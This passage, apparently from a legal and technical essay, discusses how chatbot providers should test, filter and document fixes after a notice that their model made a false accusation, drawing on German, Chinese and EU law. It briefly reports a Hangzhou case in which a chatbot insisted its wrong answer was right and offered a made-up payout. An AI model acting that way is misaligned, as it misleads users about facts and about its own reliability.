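The best published figures for ordinary traffic come from a newer version of Anthropic's weapons filters, which works in two stages. A probe that needs little computing reads the model's internal calculations to screen every conversation, and a stronger classifier examines only what the probe flags. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran this system in the background on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05 per cent, about an eighth of the earlier version's rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same figure as the refusal rate for harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and puts the extra computing at only about 1 per cent on Claude Opus 4.0. This false-block rate is half the one in the second example, but on 100 million outputs a day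 it would still mean 50,000 mistakes.

In Anthropic's tests, people made 198,000 attempts to get around the filters and found one serious vulnerability. That result is impressive against attackers, but it isn't a detection rate in the sense used here, because it doesn't measure the share of false accusations a similar filter would catch when customers ask innocent questions.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how often its filters caught forbidden images, such as violent or sexual ones, in a test with prompts designed to produce them. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules, according to an automated grader that judged each image ten times. The filters caught 658 of them, or 96.1 per cent. In a mode that reasons before drawing, they caught only 406 of 464, or 87.5 per cent. Yet about 99 per cent of outcomes were safe in both modes, because the reasoning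 mode produced far fewer forbidden images in the first place. A court that looked only at the detection rate would think the reasoning mode much worse. The card does not report how often the filters blocked permitted images.

Some classifiers take a written policy as input, so a provider could add Weiss's claim without any training. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 score of 82.9 per cent for the larger of two such classifiers on a set of moderation examples from 2022. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of blocks that are correct, so neither can be worked out from the score alone. The share of correct blocks also depends on how common harmful examples are in the test, as the table above shows. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better.

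A detection rate also depends on how hard the test cases are. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for invented citations. One approach, using only the DOI (a publication's identification number), caught 57 per cent of the easiest fakes but only 12 and 9 per cent in the two harder groups. A provider could therefore inflate its detection rate for Weiss by testing mostly on easy cases, such as answers that contain the words "convicted of fraud".

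### What a clean test proves

Suppose the provider improves the filter, asks about Weiss n times and never sees the accusation. If the true recurrence rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment does not cause the effect. The number 3 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains how to choose another level, and for 99 per cent the number is about 4.6.

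After 3,000 clean trials, the provider can be fairly confident that the recurrence rate is below 0.1 per cent. At 2,000 answers about Weiss a day, that result is consistent with anything from no repetitions to about two a day. To be equally confident that it should expect less than one repetition over a given period, the provider needs about three times as many clean trials as there will be answers in that period, which means 6,000 trials for one day and about 2.2 million for a year.

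A German injunction sets no rate at which a model may repeat a false claim. For example, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, the Hamburg order about Campact obliges xAI to ensure that Grok no longer makes the false claim. At the maximum fine of €250,000 per breach, two repetitions a day would cost xAI €500,000 a day.

The actual risk is much smaller. The BGH's *Ordnungsmittelverfahren wegen Verstoßes gegen einen Unterlassungstitel* (2020) concerned an agency for foreign medical degrees that kept sending out forbidden advertising claims. The court confirmed that a fine requires fault and that closely connected repetitions can be treated as one breach. Two identical emails sent 19 seconds apart counted as one breach, but emails sent in April and June counted separately because the agency had received an application to fine it in the meantime and must have decided again to carry on. The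 BGH let two fines of €15,000 stand.

Fines can be lower still. In *Ordnungsgeld wegen Zuwiderhandlung gegen Unterlassungsurteil* (2025), LG München I fined a company €1,500 for leaving a forbidden statement online, although it had imposed €65,000 in another case (LG München I, 2024).

It is unclear how these rules apply to a chatbot. The agency had also reworded its claims slightly, which the BGH took as a sign of a new decision to break the order. A chatbot routinely rewords its answers without anyone making a decision. But if Weiss reports a repetition, somebody at the provider has to decide whether the filter is good enough, and a court could reasonably treat any later repetition as a separate breach.

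The fault requirement makes test results useful to the provider, even though LG München I did not regard changed overviews as removing the risk of repetition. A provider that ran thousands of trials without the accusation appearing has a decent argument that a single recurrence was not its fault. That argument is weak if the provider's own tests showed one accusation in 200 answers and it left the filter unchanged. This might lead companies to avoid testing, but they would then have little evidence that they had taken care.

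### Choosing the questions

The rule of three holds only for the mix of questions in the test. In the notation used earlier, P(C | x) is the chance that question x produces the accusation. If w(x) is the share of relevant requests that consist of question x, the recurrence rate is

R = the sum of w(x) × P(C | x) over all questions x.

Asking the question in Weiss's letter 3,000 times measures P(C | x) for that question alone. To estimate R, the provider should draw its questions from real ones where privacy permits, and otherwise write many variants. These should include:

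- paraphrases, and questions that do not name her, such as which bakers in Kassel have a criminal record
- the main languages of the service, since a filter may work worse in some of them
- follow-up questions, because the accusation may appear only in the third or fourth answer
- web search both on and off.

OpenAI built a safety test of this kind for GPT-5, using conversations that resemble real use, in multiple languages and with several rounds of questions and answers. Tests also need to cover a variety of methods. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that researchers got ChatGPT to produce such an image by another method after OpenAI said it had fixed the problem.

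The provider should also calculate the bound for each group of questions separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups. If only 100 of 3,000 clean trials were in Turkish, the bound for Turkish speakers is 3 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent overall.

Testing for false blocks requires harmless answers that look dangerous, such as a statement that Weiss has no convictions, a report on her complaint, and an accurate article about another Anna Weiss who does have a conviction. The tests should also include ordinary traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on filters for Google's chatbot, measures false alarms separately for short prompts that tend to trigger the filter needlessly and for long samples of random traffic. The developers used the long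 samples only for the final test, so the filter could not have been trained to pass it.

Someone also has to grade the test answers, and few companies will pay people to read 3,000 answers about one person. An automated grader can do it, provided it is not the same classifier as the filter. Otherwise it will miss the same accusations that the filter missed, and every test will show none. Even a separate grader makes mistakes. If it detects 90 per cent of the accusations that get through, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n. People should therefore check a sample of its grades.

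### Testing again after an update

A clean result applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test. A new model, new standing instructions or a change to the search tool can make the accusation reappear. Software engineers call the remedy regression testing, which means repeating old tests after each change to check that what used to work still does.

In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI reports running the same set of hostile prompts on the old image model and two new ones. Unsafe images reached the user in 1.64 per cent of cases with the old model, and in 1.09 and 1.41 per cent with the new ones. In the category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, however, the rate rose from 2.45 per cent to 2.86 and 3.27 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the new models may be no safer than the old one overall, and no worse on wrongdoing. But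 an average could hide a real rise in one category, which is a good reason to keep a separate result for each notice.

Figures from different tests are hard to compare. The old model let through 0.9 per cent in its own system card but 1.64 per cent in the later one, where it was the baseline, presumably because the tests differed. A provider should keep a fixed set of questions about Weiss to compare results over time, and also test with new questions so that engineers do not end up tuning the filter to the fixed set.

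### Ten thousand notices

The running cost of a single notice is small. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) measured a filter based on gpt-oss-safeguard at about a tenth of a cent and 0.45 seconds per response, on one graphics processor. Checking 2,000 answers a day about Weiss would cost about $2. Checking 100 million outputs a day would cost $100,000, so large services run a cheaper screen first. If s is the cost of the screen, c the cost of the full check and p the share of outputs that need it, the average cost per output is s + pc. With p at 1 per cent, the full checks for 100 million outputs cost $1,000.

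The cheaper first screen can then account for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues report that in an intermediate version of Anthropic's system, the first classifier accounted for roughly 77 per cent of the cost, and only about 10 per cent of traffic reached the second. Screening on this scale is nonetheless established practice. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI runs a fast classifier followed by a reasoning model on all traffic of GPT-5's thinking models to prevent biological misuse.

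Looking for evidence costs much more than recognising a known claim. *VEX-Bench* (2026) had AI models write false articles and an AI agent check them. With the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and over 20 cents to check. Across all models, web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the cost of checking. *ClaimCheck* (2025) used small models to check 100 claims for about $1, compared with $3 for GPT-4o with web search.

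Speed also matters if the user is waiting. The checkers in *InFi-Check* (2026) took 34 to 38 seconds for long claims about long documents, though shorter claims should take less. *VERITYGATE* (2026) checked 14 claims against structured data in about nine millionths of a second, using fixed rules on one processor core. That would suit a chatbot that quotes company accounts, but a false claim that someone was convicted of fraud is harder to check this way, because no public database lists people without fraud convictions.

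Testing becomes expensive once a provider has accepted 10,000 notices. If it runs 3,000 trials for each notice after every model update, it needs 30 million answers. At a tenth of a cent to generate each answer and another tenth to grade it, one round costs $60,000, and an expensive model would raise that figure. Running 300 trials per notice cuts the cost to $6,000 but raises the bound to 1 per cent. It would make sense to run most of the trials on people whom users often ask about and on claims that have reappeared before.

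False blocks also add up. If each of the 10,000 entries has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly blocking an unrelated answer, together they would wrongly block about 1 per cent of all answers, or a million a day on the large service. No single entry would look faulty, so the provider has to measure the false-block rate of the whole list on ordinary traffic as well as testing each entry.

### The record to keep

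If Weiss reports the accusation again in March, the provider will need to show what it did in November. She or a court could check this using the following record, whose results are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Notice and decision | Letter of 3 November 2026. A named employee accepted it on 5 November after finding no source for a conviction |
| Output class | Any statement that Anna Weiss, the baker in Kassel, has a fraud conviction, in any wording or language |
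| Service tested | Versions of the model, filter and standing instructions; web search on and off |
| Test before any change | 148 accusations in 3,000 answers (4.9%) |
| Test after adding the filter, 6 November | 14 accusations in 3,000 answers (0.5%); 38 of 1,900 harmless answers blocked (2%) |
| Test after also requiring a source, 10 November | No accusations in 3,000 answers (upper bound 0.1%); 41 of 1,900 harmless answers blocked (2.2%) |
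| Test method | All questions, with results for each language; the grader used, and how often people disagreed with it |
| Live results | Blocks per week, and the share that were right in a sample read by staff |
| Later events | Each retest after an update, each new complaint, and what the provider did about it |

Without the test before any change, a clean result might mean only that the questions never triggered the accusation. The failed test of 6 November also belongs in the record because it is why the provider added a second measure. The weekly number of blocks is harder to interpret. If it suddenly drops, only a new test will show whether the model has stopped making the accusation or the filter has stopped recognising it.

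A provider that buys its filter from another company may not know the filter's error rates. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* notes that buyers of tools for detecting child abuse images typically cannot determine important aspects of their performance, such as the share of AI-generated images the tools miss. The provider can still run the tests in the table, because they require access only to its own chatbot.

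## How much effort is reasonable

Anna Weiss's provider could always do more, such as running 30,000 tests instead of 3,000, paying people to read every answer about her before it appears, or training a new model from scratch. A duty of care requires much less, because it is limited to what is possible and reasonable.

### Possible, and reasonable to expect

In German law, the point at which this limit matters depends on how a court classifies the provider. If Weiss's provider is an indirect interferer, it breaches its duty only if it failed to take a step it could reasonably have taken. If it is a direct interferer, Weiss can get an injunction however hard the provider tried, as happened to OpenAI in the song lyrics case. The provider's efforts still count if she claims damages or asks the court to fine it for a repetition.

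Feng describes the standard of care as a "flexible system" in which the judge weighs the considerations in each case by their importance. People must arrange their activities to avoid harming others, as long as the effort required is proportionate.

The seriousness of the harm usually matters most, which may partly explain the exception the BGH suggested in 2013 for child sexual abuse material. Probability matters too, since an accusation that appears in one answer in 20 justifies more work than one in a million. Courts also consider how much control the provider has. For example, Google could check its overviews more easily than its autocomplete suggestions.

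The burden of a measure includes the lawful answers it suppresses as well as the staff and computing it requires. Blocking a person's name is more burdensome than it looks because it also suppresses lawful answers about that person.

Courts are also reluctant to impose a duty that would put a lawful company out of business. In a 2004 case about counterfeit Rolex watches on an auction site, the BGH held that the operator did not have to examine every offer before publication, because this would call its whole business model into question. A company that makes this argument should have to support it with evidence, which Google did not do in Munich. The argument is weak if the company can withdraw the harmful function and keep the rest of the service, as X could have done with Grok's image editing.

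The standard changes with the technology. Feng notes that a new technical possibility can become the standard, and that an established measure can stop being the standard when people recognise its dangers. In 2013 a list of forbidden phrases was a reasonable response to a complaint about autocomplete. A chatbot provider that relies on such a list today will have trouble explaining why it did not use a filter that compares meaning.

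This flexibility makes it hard for a provider to know in advance what a court will expect. Following a published rule or code helps, but Feng warns that it may not be enough in special circumstances. A provider that chooses a different method must prove that its method works equally well.

### Burden, probability and loss

In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar weighing as a formula. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the loss L:

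B < P × L.

If a provider has several measures to choose from, P should be the additional reduction in probability from each one. Suppose that 1,000 people a year ask about Weiss and that 5 per cent of the answers accuse her. One in ten people who read the accusation would otherwise have ordered a cake that earned her €400, so each accusing answer costs her €40 on average. These figures, like those in the table, are invented.

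| Measure | Accusing answers a year | Loss prevented | Cost | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the claim to a filter | Falls from 50 to 5 | €1,800 | €200 | Yes |
| Also require a source for the claim | Falls from 5 to 0.5 | €180 | €100 | Yes |
| Also retrain the model for her alone | Falls from 0.5 to 0 | €20 | €50,000 | No |

If the filter also blocks 19 harmless answers a year, each worth €1 to the user, its cost rises to €219, still far below €1,800. Retraining does not seem worth €50,000 for one person, but if a single round could deal with 10,000 notices, it would cost €5 per notice and prevent €20 of loss for each. A provider can therefore have good reason to filter the claim now and wait until the next update to change the model.

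Weiss's letter also changes the costs in the formula, because the provider no longer has to look for her. Suppose that the chatbot invents convictions for one private individual in 1,000, and that checking one person costs €200. Without a letter, finding one victim would cost about €200,000, to prevent a loss of €1,800. Feng makes the general point that notices drastically reduce the cost of preventing further harm because they identify the content. But the high cost of searching is an argument only against checking people one by one. A general rule that the chatbot needs a source before it accuses anyone of a crime might be worth its cost before any letter arrives.

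A court also has to decide whose costs and benefits to count. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) defends negligence as the main basis for liability, partly because it better accounts for benefits to people other than the developer. The same reasoning applies to harm. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) points out that retraining a model may benefit society even when it costs the company more than it gains. A provider that compares the cost of a filter only with its own expected legal bills will do too little, because most victims never sue.

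The formula works worst for harm to a person's dignity. A woman may lose no money when Grok alters a photo to undress her, and an unemployed man may lose none when a chatbot falsely calls him a thief. If L includes only lost income, the provider owes the least care to the people with the lowest incomes.

Courts can't easily use the damages they award to decide how much effort is reasonable. The victim's losses are hard to calculate, so courts will mostly have to set a sum at their discretion or use one fixed by statute, according to L. Xu (2025) in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, an article on damages for harm by generative AI. Xu thinks these sums should be modest, and should usually include nothing for emotional harm, because a chatbot's answer often reaches few people. That may be a fair limit on compensation, but awards this modest would justify only modest precautions. Xu's reason also fits poorly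 with images that Grok posted publicly, where many people could see them.

A better approach is to use the formula to choose between measures, but set a minimum for serious violations regardless of cost. A provider should have to stop its model from producing sexualised images of real people even if this costs more than any court would award, and withdraw the function if it can't. For a wrong date of birth, what the provider must do can reasonably depend on cost.

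### Measures in Chinese law

Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, sets out what a provider must do when it discovers illegal content. As summarised by Cheng (2026) in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, an article on damage to reputation by generative AI, the provider must promptly stop generating and transmitting the content and remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities.

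A complaint or the provider's own tests can lead to such a discovery. The April 2023 draft gave providers three months to prevent repetition through further training. The final version dropped this deadline, which was sensible if a filter already works, but victims now have no date by which to expect a lasting repair. Europe should not copy the whole list. Chinese law bans a much wider range of content, including political speech, so a duty to report banned content to the state would be dangerous elsewhere.

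The Guangzhou Internet Court applied the Interim Measures on 8 February 2024, in a case about Ultraman, a Japanese television hero. Paying users of a website that the judgment calls "Tab" could request pictures of him. After the claimant sued, the company blocked requests containing "Ultraman". According to Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*, users could still get the pictures by asking for "Tiga", a character in the series.

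The court ordered the company to stop generating images substantially similar to the protected works. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* explains that users could still use words related to Ultraman as long as the resulting images were not too similar. The order concerned the output, so a longer list of forbidden words would have been neither necessary nor enough to comply. 呉 (2025) recounts in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察* that the court refused to order the company to delete Ultraman from the training data, because the company used another company's model and had not done the training.

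In setting damages, the court found that the site lacked a complaint channel, a warning to users about infringing other people's rights, and labels identifying the images as AI-generated. These measures are cheap, and the court said that providers should take "reasonable and affordable precautions" without bearing too heavy a burden while the industry is young. It awarded 10,000 yuan (about €1,270) of the 300,000 claimed, partly because the company's keyword filter had prevented some infringements. The filter was imperfect, however, and the court still made the order against the company.

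The complaint channel would matter most to someone in Weiss's position. Her customer already knew that a machine wrote the answer, so a label would have given him no new information.

### When users train the model

The Hangzhou courts expected more of a platform that let users train and share LoRA models, which are small files that adjust a larger image model, for example so that it reliably draws one character. Users had uploaded Ultraman pictures to make such a file, and other users could apply it to create new pictures of him.

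CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology Co* reports that the platform argued it was a neutral tool with a notice-and-takedown procedure. It lost at first instance and again on 30 December 2024 in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court (cases (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong 10331 and 10332). The courts held it liable for contributing to its users' infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan.

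China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* explains why the court of first instance found that the platform should have known about the infringement, even though it did not have to review every upload in advance. The platform earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models. Ultraman was famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the platform's home page. An image generator's output is usually random and hard for the provider to foresee, but the add-on made the generator produce images of Ultraman consistently.

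The appeal judgment, which Cheng quotes, lists further considerations: the nature of the service, the state of the technology, the cost and feasibility of a safer design, the effect of the available measures, and the consequences of liability for the industry. A provider is not at fault if it can show that it took measures in line with the technology of the time and still could not prevent the harm. This is close to the German approach, except that the judges openly consider the industry's interests. Those interests deserve little weight in a case like Weiss's, because she has no reason to accept damage to her reputation for the industry's benefit.

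The Hangzhou platform blocked the material after it learned of the lawsuit, and the court took this as proof that it could have done so earlier. This reasoning could make companies hesitate to make repairs while a dispute is pending. American courts generally don't admit later repairs as evidence of negligence for this reason. The Guangzhou court's approach of reducing damages for a prompt but imperfect repair gives companies a better incentive.

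A platform can meet the higher standard. On 3 November 2025 a court in Shanghai cleared a platform whose user had trained and published an add-on that generated images of Medusa, a character from an animated series, and held only the user liable. HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* reports that the platform had a complaint and review procedure, promptly removed the infringing models, updated its screening and forwarded the claimant's notices to the user. Together, the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases suggest that notice and takedown can be enough for a platform that also improves its screening, but not for one that has infringing pictures on its home page.

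Weiss's provider is not much like either platform, because no user trained its model to accuse her. The comparison would fit better if the provider let users publish their own chatbots and someone built one to spread the accusation. The provider could then inspect that chatbot, whose output would be as predictable as the Ultraman pictures.

### A wrong answer about a university

A Hangzhou ruling of December 2025 dealt with false text. On 29 June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about one of the campuses. When he corrected it, it still responded that the information was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It acknowledged the mistake only after he entered the university's official information, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*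 (2026) reports that the judgment is final.

The court held that the chatbot's offer did not bind the company. It also held that the chatbot was a service, not a product, so Liang had to show fault. The court found it sufficient that the company had prominently warned users that answers might be wrong and had used common methods of improving accuracy, such as retrieving documents. Liang had also failed to prove any loss.

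CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) adds that the court considered it technically unfeasible for a general chatbot to check the accuracy of every answer. The court expected more of services for health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship, and of any service dealing with illegal content.

Weiss's provider could cite this case, but it would help only partly. Liang complained of wasted effort and a lost opportunity, and the court stressed that he was not asserting a right such as the right to reputation. He had also seen the warnings and could check the university's website. Weiss is not a user, and a warning helps her only if it stops her customer from believing the accusation.

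It is less clear which standard the Hangzhou court would apply to her. In a comment printed with 浙江法治报's report, Cheng says a provider must actually prevent content that the law prohibits, so producing it is enough to show fault. For accuracy, the provider owes only a reasonable effort. An invented fraud conviction is inaccurate, but it also harms her reputation, which the Interim Measures require providers to respect. In his own article, Cheng treats accuracy duties as duties of effort, so a false answer alone would not prove a breach. That seems the better reading for the period before her letter.

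The provider's position gets much worse after the letter. Cheng considers a provider an intentional wrongdoer if it knows, or should know, that its model will produce defamatory statements and does nothing to stop or correct them. For answers generated without web search, he thinks a court should consider how hard it is to eliminate invented statements with current technology. When the model does use search, he considers the provider to have taken enough care if it cites a real page that supports the statement, but negligent if no accessible source supports it.

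Google's overview in the Munich case would fail this test, because no page connected the publishers with the scam. The test is too lenient once a victim has sent evidence that the cited page is wrong. The provider then has only one page to examine, so it can't argue that checking the whole internet is too difficult.

### What EU rules add

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary code for companies that train general-purpose models. Under its copyright chapter, signatories commit to adopt appropriate and proportionate safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. They must also name a contact for rightholders and accept electronic complaints about breaches of these commitments. They must handle precise, substantiated complaints diligently and within a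 reasonable time.

The code does not define "reasonable time", and a songwriter would have to argue that a copied lyric reveals inadequate safeguards. The chapter does not cover Weiss's reputation, but a signatory's promise to receive complaints and limit outputs for copyright makes it harder for the company to claim that these steps are beyond its means. Under Feng's approach, a court could use the code as an indication of the necessary care, but not as proof that a company has done enough.

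The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will apply to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, so liability does not depend on notice. But Feng points out that the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes violations of personality rights and copyright, so neither Weiss nor the songwriter can use it. Her lost wedding orders do not count either, because they do not result from any of the kinds of damage the directive covers.

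The directive might help a user who follows a chatbot's advice and eats a poisonous mushroom. Feng doubts that the directive covers outputs, because a defect must lie in the product and an output is not a product. One could reply that the AI system is the product and the dangerous answer is evidence of its defect. Courts will have to decide between these readings.

The European Commission withdrew its draft AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a provider's fault had caused a harmful output. How much effort a court can expect from a provider over false accusations therefore still depends mainly on national law.

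### A proposed timetable

The timetable below combines the German test, the Chinese rulings and the measures that providers already have. No court or statute prescribes it, and its deadlines are proposals. They run from the moment a provider receives a notice that it can understand and check.

| Reported output | Outputs covered | Within 48 hours | Within 7 days | By the next model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
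| Sexualised image of a real person without consent | All such images, of anyone | Remove published copies; block such requests or switch off the function | Restore the function only if tests show that new safeguards work | Train the model to refuse; repeat the tests |
| False accusation of a serious crime against a private individual | The same claim in any wording or language | Confirm receipt; withhold the claim if the notice is credible and a search finds no source | Have a person decide; filter the claim, test the filter and report back | Use the case in training; repeat the tests |
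| The same accusation | Other accusations of crime against the same person | No separate step | Require a reliable source | Check that the requirement still works |
| The same accusation | Accusations of crime against anyone | No separate step | Record the failure and look for a pattern | Reduce guessing; extend the source requirement if the pattern justifies it |
| Less serious error, such as a wrong date of birth | The same error in any wording | No separate step | Confirm receipt and check the facts; correct within 30 days | Repeat the tests |

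The 48-hour limit for images matches the American and British removal deadlines. For accusations of crime, the limit applies only to a provisional measure. If Weiss is lying, users miss one true statement for a few days, but if she is honest, more people read a false one each day. This reasoning is weaker for a politician shortly before an election, when withholding a real conviction for two days could affect the result. The provider should leave an accusation against a public figure in place until a person has reviewed it, unless it is obviously invented.

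Seven days should be enough for the decision, because the provider needs only one employee to read the evidence and an engineer to add the claim to an existing filter. If the evidence is unclear, the provider should ask for more within the same week. It could also correct the accusation for users who had read it. Xu suggests sending them a clarification or publishing one on a separate page. Sending it directly seems better for Weiss, since a public page would spread the accusation to people who had never heard of it. But the provider should send it only if it can identify those users from records it already keeps.

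The last column of the table follows the provider's own schedule. A provider that rarely updates its model can leave the filter in place as long as the filter keeps passing its tests. If the filter fails, the provider needs another measure immediately.

A small company that doesn't have a meaning-based filter ready can stop its chatbot from answering questions about private individuals' criminal records until it has one. The company's size is a reason to accept this blunter measure for a while, but it should still stop the chatbot from accusing Weiss, since it chose to offer a service that answers questions about people.

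## Who in the supply chain must act

Anna Weiss will send her letter to the company whose name her customer saw on the screen. That company may not have trained the model, and the company that did may never learn of her complaint.

### One letter, four addresses

The simplest case is a company that runs its own model in its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The company that receives the notice is then the one that can do everything the previous sections described.

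Suppose instead that the customer used a city guide on the website of Kassel's tourist office, which sends each question to a developer's model through an interface. The office can filter the guide's answers and add instructions, but only the developer can change the model's parameters. The developer could also filter the traffic that passes through its servers, unless it has promised its business customers not to read that traffic.

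The office might also download a published model and run it on rented computers. The developer would then see none of the model's answers, but the office could retrain its own copy if it had someone who knew how. If the customer runs the model on his own laptop, no company is offering him a service, so Weiss can write only to the developer.

Finally, someone might train a published model further on gossip from a local forum and upload the result to a site that hosts such models. In this case, Weiss can give the site a URL. The site can delete the file quickly, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

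| Arrangement | Who receives the letter | Who can see and filter the answers | Who can change the model | How soon a fix arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model in own chatbot | The company | The company | The company | Days for a filter, weeks for the model |
| Another company's model through an interface | The business | The business, and the developer if its contracts allow | The developer | Days for a filter; weeks or months for the model, plus the time the business needs to switch |
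| Downloaded model | Whoever offers it to the public, otherwise the developer | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it, for that copy; the developer, for later versions | Days for one copy; never for users who do not update |
| Site hosting users' models | The site | Whoever runs the model, including the site if it does so for visitors | The uploader, or anyone with a copy | Minutes to days for deletion; never for existing copies |

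### Feng's allocation

Feng allocates duties according to how much control each company has over the outputs. A business that builds a model into its own product is a provider of an AI system, even if it only adds a user interface. Once a provider knows that a specific output is illegal, it must filter its outputs to keep that output from reappearing. Services open to the public must also accept notices from victims and trusted flaggers.

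The developer that supplies the office would owe her nothing, even if she wrote to it directly. Feng exempts developers that serve businesses or release open-source models from acting on notices and from filtering outputs. Feng argues that business customers can better foresee what might go wrong because they decide what the model is for, and that they have clearer regulatory responsibilities. Contracts can also spread the risk. Microsoft and Google, for example, promise to cover certain claims against business customers that use the required filters. Open-source developers are exempt because they have lost control of how others use their models.

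The exemption depends on the service, so a company that runs a public chatbot and also sells the same model to businesses must filter the chatbot.

Services that create a particularly high risk owe a stricter duty of care, and may have to look for infringements before anyone complains. Feng's example, which draws on the Hangzhou ruling about Ultraman, is a platform where users train and share LoRA models. Commercial use alone does not justify this stricter duty. However, a developer may be able to reduce its liability by releasing a model under a non-commercial licence and actively preventing commercial use.

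The argument from foresight works best for specialised products. A company that sells a tool for drawing cartoon characters can foresee copyright claims. A tourist office knows that people will ask its guide about bakers, but it is no better able than the developer to foresee that the model will invent a conviction for one of them. The contracts do not help Weiss either, because Microsoft's promise is limited to copyright, and even a broader one would only change who pays.

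### A small business that cannot alter the model

A tourist office with three employees has inexpensive ways to comply with Feng's allocation, even if it may seem harsh on so small an office. It could limit the guide to opening hours, addresses and sights. Users would lose almost nothing, since they don't need a city guide to look up criminal records. The Hamm court likewise held a small business, the medical practice, responsible for its chatbot's answers.

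A small company that sells a general chatbot has less room to narrow its product, so it would need a filter. It could buy one from the developer or a third party.

### The same accusation in 400 products

The allocation works less well if the accusation comes from the model itself, because every product built on that model may then repeat it. Suppose 400 businesses use the model. Weiss would have to find out which of their products accuse her and write to each company. If every business spent €200 adding her claim to a filter, as in the earlier example, the total would be €80,000. The developer could add the claim once, at the interface that all their traffic passes through, although it would also have to pay for running the check.

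Feng notes that lawyers often call hosts the "cheapest cost avoiders", meaning they can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. By that test, the developer should deal with a defect that many products share. Her exemption leaves the task to the 400 businesses, none of which can correct the cause.

There are good reasons to limit the developer's duty. Businesses expect their traffic to be confidential. A central filter could also obstruct a law firm using the same model to work on Weiss's case. And the developer cannot tell from one answer whether the model invented the accusation or found it in the business's own documents.

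The tourist office can check that last point by turning off its documents and instructions and repeating the question enough times. If the accusation still appears, the developer should have to act. It could filter the accusation by default, let customers with a good reason turn the filter off, and use the case when it next trains the model.

### Passing notices up and corrections down

This works only if the office has a duty to forward the complaint. It could have a week, say, to send the developer the question, the answer, the model version and its test results. It should ask Weiss before forwarding her name and has no need to pass on her certificate of conduct. The developer would then have to tell the office what it will do and by when.

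The developer should tell its business customers when a corrected model is available, but it should not send all 400 of them a list of people and the false accusations against them. The businesses should check that the new version works in their products and switch to it within a reasonable time. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, draw a comparison with security flaws. A company that knows about a flaw in a software component and keeps distributing it without the available fix could reasonably be considered careless.

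The AI Act requires less than this. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must give businesses that build on their models up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the contents, such as the model's intended tasks, its licence and the type of data used to train it. The Act also covers developers outside the EU that place models on the EU market, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The tourist office might learn from this documentation that the model sometimes invents facts, but not that it invents a conviction for Weiss.

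Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Article 89 lets a business complain to the authorities that a developer has breached the Act. Neither article requires the business to forward a victim's letter to the developer, or the developer to answer it.

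Most open-source models are exempt even from the duty to supply documentation. The exemption has transparency conditions, which the European Commission explains in its guidelines, as summarised by EUbusiness. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the guidelines also cover when modifying a model transfers a developer's obligations to someone else. Their indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which is far more than someone would need to train a model on forum gossip.

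### After a model has been downloaded

Feng's exemption is most persuasive for published models, because the developer cannot see or filter what other people's copies produce. The developer also cannot recall the copies or shut them down remotely, since they do not communicate with the original. In April 2024, Microsoft released a model called WizardLM-2 and promptly deleted it because the company had skipped a test for toxic output. Gagnon and colleagues report that users had already downloaded and reshared the model, and that Microsoft could not withdraw the licence.

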